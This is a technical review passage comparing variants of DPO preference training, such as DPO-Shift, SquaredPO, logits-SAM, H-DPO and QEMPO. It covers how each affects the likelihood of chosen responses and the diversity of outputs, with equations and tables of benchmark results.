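The many proposed changes to DPO act on different quantities. Some keep the probability of the chosen response from falling, others weaken the negative gradient, and a few set the entropy of the model's distribution directly. Most papers measure little beyond the quantity they target, so those that show a method prevents displacement usually give no evidence about diversity, and vice versa.

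### Balancing the upward and downward pushes

Most methods that protect the chosen response change how strongly an update pushes each response. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, write the update on one pair as d_c s_c − d_r s_r. Here s_c and s_r are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters, and the loss determines the positive weights d_c and d_r. For a small step, the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to

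$$d_c \lVert s_c \rVert^2 - d_r \langle s_c, s_r \rangle$$

The first term is the upward push. The second is the part of the downward push that reaches the chosen response through shared parameters. If κ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is usually positive, the chosen response keeps its probability and the rejected one does not gain when

$$\kappa\,\frac{\lVert s_r \rVert}{\lVert s_c \rVert} \;\le\; \frac{d_c}{d_r} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\frac{\lVert s_r \rVert}{\lVert s_c \rVert}$$

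Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Both responses lose probability below it, and both gain above it.

In DPO, d_c/d_r is always 1. Suppose κ is 0.8. If the two gradients are equally long, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.25, and DPO's ratio falls inside it. If the rejected response's gradient is 1.5 times as long, the band runs from 1.2 to 1.875, and DPO lowers the likelihood of both responses. The condition covers one pair at a time, so it leaves out the effects of other pairs.

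The table shows how three remedies change the ratio. Here u_c and u_r are the chosen and rejected log-ratios from the original loss, and βw is the weight DPO normally gives both gradient terms.

| Method | Loss on one pair | d_c/d_r |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β[u_c − u_r]) | 1 |
| Likelihood term | DPO loss − λ log π_θ(y_c) | 1 + λ/(βw) |
| DPO-Positive | −log σ(β[u_c − u_r − λ max(0, −u_c)]) | 1 + λ if u_c < 0, otherwise 1 |
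| DPO-Shift | −log σ(β[u_c − φu_r]), with φ < 1 | 1/φ |

### Likelihood terms and DPO-Positive

In 2024, Pang and colleagues added a likelihood term to the DPO loss, which amounts to continuing SFT on the chosen responses during DPO. The same year, Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when a chosen response is less likely under the model being trained than under the reference model.

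A likelihood term can push d_c/d_r past the upper edge of the band. The DPO part of the update weakens as the margin grows, but the likelihood part keeps its weight, so the ratio keeps rising. Chen and colleagues observed this with contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which combines a likelihood term with a preference loss that has no reference model. The ratio often reached or passed the upper edge, and both responses gained probability.

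Entropy can collapse or rise when training protects the likelihood of the chosen response. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online mathematics runs, entropy collapsed despite a likelihood term. Token entropy kept rising under Shi and colleagues' hinge loss, which included a penalty similar to DPO-Positive's.

### DPO-Shift

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor φ slightly below 1. Lowering both responses' log-probabilities by the same amount then increases the loss. If both log-ratios fall by 100 nats, the weighted difference between them falls by 5 nats at φ = 0.95. With φ above 1, the same fall would reduce the loss, so training could lower both probabilities without limit. This probably explains why Llama-3-8B began to produce unreadable text at φ = 1.05.

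But DPO-Shift weakens the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. Yang and colleagues show that, for one training step, its effects on the chosen log-probability and on a smoothed measure of ranking accuracy both differ from DPO's in proportion to 1 − φ. On UltraFeedback test pairs, the calculated difference from DPO was positive for the chosen log-probability in 71% of pairs and negative for the ranking measure in 82%.

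After one epoch on UltraFeedback, the perplexity of held-out chosen responses was 19.0 under DPO and 4.5 with φ = 0.95. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean token probability, so that mean was about 0.05 under DPO and 0.22 with φ = 0.95. Perplexity here measures how well the model predicts text from other sources, not how varied its own answers are, although Yang and colleagues describe it as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

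DPO-Shift had a mixed effect on quality. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that a judge model scores from 1 to 10, Llama-3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with φ = 0.9 and 6.12 with φ = 0.5. For Qwen2-7B, none of the ten fixed values of φ beat DPO's 6.88, although raising φ gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave 7.04. The researchers tried 16 settings per model, so some of the best results may be due to chance. DPO-Shift also beat DPO in direct comparisons when φ was close to 1. But the judge's verdicts took into account how close each response came to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method that keeps chosen responses likely.

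### Reward calibration

One value of φ cannot suit every pair. In the example where the band runs from 1.2 to 1.875, φ = 0.75 gives a ratio of 1.33, which is inside the band, but φ = 0.95 gives 1.05, which is below it. Chen and colleagues instead adjust the ratio during training. Their method, reward calibration, leaves the value of the loss unchanged but rescales the two gradients so that

$$\frac{d_c}{d_r} = \frac{\lVert s_r \rVert}{\lVert s_c \rVert}$$

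This is the centre of the band on a logarithmic scale, so it leaves the most room for error in both directions. To save computation, the method estimates the gradient lengths from the output layer or the last trainable layers and smooths the ratios over time. With these shortcuts, training Mistral-7B took about 11.4 hours instead of 11.

Calibrated runs more often lowered the likelihood of the rejected response while preserving that of the chosen one, usually after a short initial stage. On Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. This gain was mostly recovery from a failed run, since the uncalibrated model scored close to chance on two multiple-choice benchmarks: 11.7% on MMLU-Pro, which usually has ten options, and 22.7% on ARC, which usually has four. Of the six other losses tested on Mistral-7B, one also failed without calibration and recovered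 with it, while the average scores of the rest changed by less than 0.4 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO improved from 44.8 to 45.3. The main experiments measured likelihoods and task performance, not diversity.

### Replacing the KL penalty

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the penalty from which DPO derives. An f-divergence compares two distributions through a function f of their ratio:

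$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)$$

KL divergence uses f(t) = t log t, where t is the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. This function is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. When the penalty covers all responses, the ratios cannot all fall to that value, because the probabilities must sum to one. But Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also corresponds to a problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. In that problem, cutting a chosen response to 37% of its reference probability reduces the penalty, and the freed probability can go to responses outside the dataset without adding to the penalty. If at least one of those outside responses has a reward at least as high as the rewards of both responses in the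 pair, every optimum leaves both responses in the pair at 37% of their reference probability or less.

They therefore look for functions whose minimum is at t = 1 or higher. They also show that f need not be convex for a DPO-style loss to exist. If f's slope has a limit as t approaches zero, the requirement is that this limit be minus infinity. Their choice, f(t) = (log t)²/2, meets both conditions and gives a loss called SquaredPO:

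$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[u_c\, e^{-u_c} - u_r\, e^{-u_r}\right]\right)$$

Pipano and colleagues interpret this as DPO with an adaptive β, which grows when the chosen response loses probability and so pushes that probability back up. But β also grows when the rejected response loses probability. If the chosen response has lost 1 nat and the rejected one 2, the downward push on the rejected response is about four times as strong as the upward push on the chosen one, which makes displacement more likely under Chen and colleagues' condition.

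A better explanation may be that the SquaredPO loss approaches zero sooner than the DPO loss. At β = 0.01, if the rejected response's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the chosen one's doesn't change, the DPO loss drops only from 0.693 to 0.668, whereas the SquaredPO loss drops to 0.0006. SquaredPO then has little loss left to push either response's probability further.

The experiments fit this reading. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. DPO's win rate against the starting model was 51.8% after one epoch and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's was 50.8% and 51.0%. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing it in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.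 SquaredPO avoided the damage of long training but barely improved on the starting model. These experiments did not measure diversity either.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

CHES filtering and SFT on both responses reduce the side effects of the negative gradient by changing the data or the starting model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* changes the update. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first moves the parameters a short distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, then calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. This favours solutions where small parameter changes do not raise the loss much.

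The paper's theory uses the same fixed-feature setting as Ren and Sutherland's proof. It splits the residual, the predicted distribution minus the target, into components along directions of different curvature. Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes. For a component e_k along a direction with curvature h_k, one step gives approximately

$$e_k \;\leftarrow\; \left(1 - \eta\, m\left[h_k + \tilde{\rho}\, h_k^2\right]\right) e_k$$

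where η is the learning rate, m is the squared length of the feature vector, and ρ̃ is a rescaled version of ρ. Ordinary gradient descent has ρ̃ = 0. The residual then shrinks when training raises a chosen token. The analysis represents a downward push on a rejected token as a negative η, which makes the residual grow, and it grows fastest where curvature is highest. The paper identifies this growth as the source of squeezing.

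In this setting, the curvature depends only on the current probabilities and is highest along trade-offs between likely tokens. In the earlier four-token example, the sharpest direction mainly exchanges probability between A and B, and about 90% of A's gain from a small push on D lies along that direction. Curvature is therefore another way to describe the movement of probability in the squeezing formula, not a separate cause, but it suggests a remedy that slows growth most where curvature is highest. If ρ̃ is −1, growth slows by 27% along the sharpest direction, where curvature is 0.27, and by only 6% along the next sharpest, where it is 0.06.

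To avoid a second pass through the whole network, the paper perturbs only the output layer W and leaves the other parameters θ alone:

$$L_{\text{logits-SAM}} = L_{\text{DPO}}\left(W + \rho\, \frac{\nabla_W L_{\text{DPO}}}{\lVert \nabla_W L_{\text{DPO}} \rVert},\; \theta\right)$$

A single positive ρ works for both responses because the DPO loss gives them opposite signs. For a rejected token, the perturbation makes that token slightly more likely and the most likely other token slightly less likely, so the gradient at the perturbed point raises the other token by less. For a chosen token, the perturbation does the reverse, which strengthens the upward push on the chosen token.

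The correction may be very small in practice. A perturbation of size ρ can change the logits at any position by at most ρ times the norm of the hidden embedding. With ρ = 0.0001 and a norm of 100, the maximum change is 0.01, which would have to accumulate over many updates to matter.

Results from tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B were nevertheless consistent with the theory. Compared with ordinary training, logits-SAM made chosen responses more likely, slowed the fall in the likelihood of rejected ones, and kept the probability of the most confident predictions from growing. The last result suggests less squeezing, but it does not measure the variety of sampled responses.

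A flatter loss does not guarantee a more varied model. In the simplified setting, the curvatures add up to one minus the sum of the squared token probabilities, so their total falls as the distribution concentrates. Logits-SAM reduced the corresponding total for Mistral-7B by 5%. The full model's loss has a more complicated form, so this reduction does not show that diversity fell, but it is not evidence that diversity was preserved either.

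Response quality mostly improved. On Anthropic-HH, Pythia's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses rose from 56.4% to 60.5%, and Mistral-7B's score on Arena-Hard rose from 19.0% to 23.1%. Training took 2% to 3% longer. But the method is sensitive to ρ. At ρ = 0.01, the win rate against the SFT model on Anthropic-HH was 65.5%, compared with 70.5% for ordinary DPO.

The paper also repeated Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. On held-out prompts, the refusal rate was 72.3% before training, 70.8% after DPO, 75.4% with logits-SAM, 78.5% with CHES filtering and 87.7% with both methods. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 prompts. If so, adding logits-SAM to DPO produced only three more refusals. The improvement from combining the two methods is more convincing because it is larger.

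### Protecting the chosen response can lower entropy

A method that stops displacement can still reduce diversity. If training raises one response's probability while the others keep their relative proportions, entropy rises until that probability reaches 1/(1 + N), where N is the effective number of other responses, and falls after that. If there are effectively four others, the threshold is 20%.

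In the earlier four-response example, the chosen response starts at a probability of 0.60, well past this point. Suppose training keeps it at 0.60 and makes it ten times as likely as the rejected response. The rejected response then has 0.06, leaving 0.34 for A and B. Even if they share it equally, entropy is 1.08 nats, slightly below the initial 1.09. If A has 0.33 and B has 0.01, entropy is 0.89 nats. Displacement allowed entropy to rise to 1.21 nats with the same loss, so preventing displacement here rules out the more diverse outcome.

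Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* that a model can give nearly all its probability to good responses while strongly favouring a few and neglecting others that are just as good.

Measurements also give little support to the assumption. SFT directly raises the probability of its target responses, yet it removed most of the semantic diversity in Olmo 3's Think line. A likelihood term could still increase diversity if the chosen responses are more varied than the model's own, because training on many different answers spreads probability among them. The effect depends on the chosen responses, so researchers need to measure it.

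### Separating entropy from the reference model

The methods that control entropy directly start by splitting the KL penalty into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is low when the model produces responses that the reference model finds likely. Ordinary DPO weights both parts by β. Slocum and colleagues keep β for the cross-entropy and give the entropy its own weight α, in a method they call Soft Preference Learning. With τ = α/β, the loss becomes

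$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_\theta(y_r)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) derives the same loss and calls it H-DPO. Setting τ = 1 gives ordinary DPO. The optimum is the DPO optimum raised to the power 1/τ and normalized, so a larger τ flattens the distribution and a smaller τ sharpens it.

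In the earlier example of a 60% majority at β = 0.1, DPO's optimum gives the preferred response 98.3% of the probability. With τ = 2 the figure is 88.4%, and with τ = 10 it is 60%, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. A larger τ can also reverse some of the concentration that SFT caused. If SFT has made one of two equally good responses fifty times as likely as the other, τ = 2 reduces that factor to about 7.

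But this loss still pushes the chosen and rejected responses with equal weight, as DPO does. It changes the margin at which training should settle but not how an update on one response affects the other, so displacement remains possible. The main experiments on these methods did not track the probability of chosen responses.

### What H-DPO measured

Omura and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback using the Zephyr recipe, with three random seeds. The table gives the entropy of the model's responses at a sampling temperature of 1, the share of two-word sequences that were distinct, and average accuracy on two benchmarks.

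| τ | Entropy | Distinct word pairs | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.72 | 0.69 | | |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 0.65 | | |
| 1 (DPO) | 1.32 | 0.63 | 26.4% | 28.8% |
| 0.95 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 27.8% | 30.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.59 | 28.8% | 29.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 28.7% | 27.8% |

Entropy rose and fell closely with τ. Omura and colleagues mainly wanted to lower it, because developers often lower the sampling temperature anyway to get better answers. Setting τ to 0.9 or 0.95 improved the average score on all four benchmarks they tested, although the gain on GSM8K was about as large as the variation between runs.

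They also report that models with a smaller τ can be more diverse at the same accuracy. That comparison varied the sampling temperature, and the sharper models kept their accuracy better at higher temperatures, so the result is consistent with the table. Training with τ above 1 helped on HumanEval when the model had more than 100 attempts at each problem. Whether higher entropy is useful therefore depends on the task and the number of attempts.

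### What Soft Preference Learning measured

Sampling at a higher temperature can also raise entropy after training, but it flattens each token's distribution separately and can change which response is most likely. Suppose a model starts with X 40% of the time and Y 60% of the time. After X, it always continues the same way. After Y, it picks one of two continuations with probabilities of 75% and 25%. The most likely response starts with Y and has a probability of 45%. At a temperature of 2, that response falls to 35%, while the response that starts with X rises to 45%. Raising τ keeps the order of responses because it flattens the optimum over whole responses.

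Slocum and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with values of τ from 1 to 11. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and paired three measures of diversity with three of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature scaling in all nine combinations. It gave a better trade-off in six of the nine when DPO used sampling rules that exclude the least likely tokens. Quality still declined when τ was large, but responses did not become mostly nonsensical the way they did at high sampling temperatures.

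In mathematics, the extra diversity helped only when problems were hard and the model had many attempts. With 128 attempts on the hardest GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning's success rate was 10% above that of ordinary DPO and 4% above that of DPO with a higher temperature. Soft Preference Learning needed 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved with 128. At 128 attempts, 30% to 40% of DPO's final answers repeated earlier ones. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best.

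### Quality-constrained entropy maximization

Pan and colleagues maximize entropy subject to a minimum average reward, set at the level that the usual KL-regularized optimum achieves. The solution of their method, QEMPO, is proportional to exp(λr) and does not contain the reference model. A second version, QEMPO-KL, adds a limit on the KL divergence. Their offline losses are

$$L_{\text{QEMPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_\theta(y_r)}\right)$$

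$$L_{\text{QEMPO-KL}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{1+\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_\theta(y_r)} - \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

Pan and colleagues present QEMPO and QEMPO-KL as distinct from Soft Preference Learning, but the offline losses have the same form. QEMPO-KL is Soft Preference Learning with α = (1 + λ₂)/λ₁ and β = λ₂/λ₁, and QEMPO is the case where β is zero. At the default settings, QEMPO-KL has τ = 1.4. Training does not enforce the quality constraint, because the constraint affects the offline losses only through these coefficients, which the researchers set by hand.

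The theoretical guarantees are also conditional. QEMPO-KL's optimum has at least as much entropy as the usual one at the values they used. Their proof that QEMPO's optimum has even more entropy requires λ to be at most λ₁/(1 + λ₂), which is about 71 at their settings, but they set λ to 250.

They trained four instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The table gives the average of the lexical, semantic and syntactic diversity scores, followed by the MT-Bench score. The DPO column shows the baseline they label RLHF, which they trained offline with Zephyr's value of β.

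| Model | Before training | DPO | Soft Preference Learning | QEMPO | QEMPO-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.9 / 6.54 | 42.5 / 6.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 44.1 / 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 38.3 / 7.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.2 / 7.84 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

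QEMPO produced more diverse outputs than DPO on all four models, with slightly higher quality. Soft Preference Learning's outputs were more diverse than DPO's on three models and less diverse on Llama-3.1-8B, and their quality was lower on both Llama models. Since all three methods share one loss, these differences show how sensitive that loss is to its coefficients and the starting model, rather than which method is better in principle. QEMPO-KL also produced lower-quality outputs than DPO on both Llama models.

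Pan and colleagues also tested online versions on mathematics problems. As with other online entropy bonuses, entropy could rise too far, and rewards then dropped sharply. They fixed this by encouraging entropy only on data with correct answers. The resulting models did about as well as the baseline when given one attempt per problem and better when given many.

### The measured effects side by side

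A dash means that the experiments discussed here include no such measurement.

| Remedy | Target | Effect on chosen probability | Effect on diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term | Chosen response | Higher, by 20 to 29 nats in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment | No gain in entropy online |
| DPO-Positive | Chosen response | – | – |
| DPO-Shift | Balance of the two pushes | Perplexity 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO | – |
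| Reward calibration | Balance of the two pushes | Preserved more often | – |
| SquaredPO | Penalty behind the loss | Falls less than under DPO | – |
| Logits-SAM | Negative gradient | Higher than under ordinary training | – |
| H-DPO | Entropy | – | Entropy from 0.98 to 1.72, against 1.32 for DPO |
| Soft Preference Learning | Entropy | – | Higher than DPO on three of four models in Pan and colleagues' test |
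| QEMPO | Entropy | – | Higher than DPO on four of four models |
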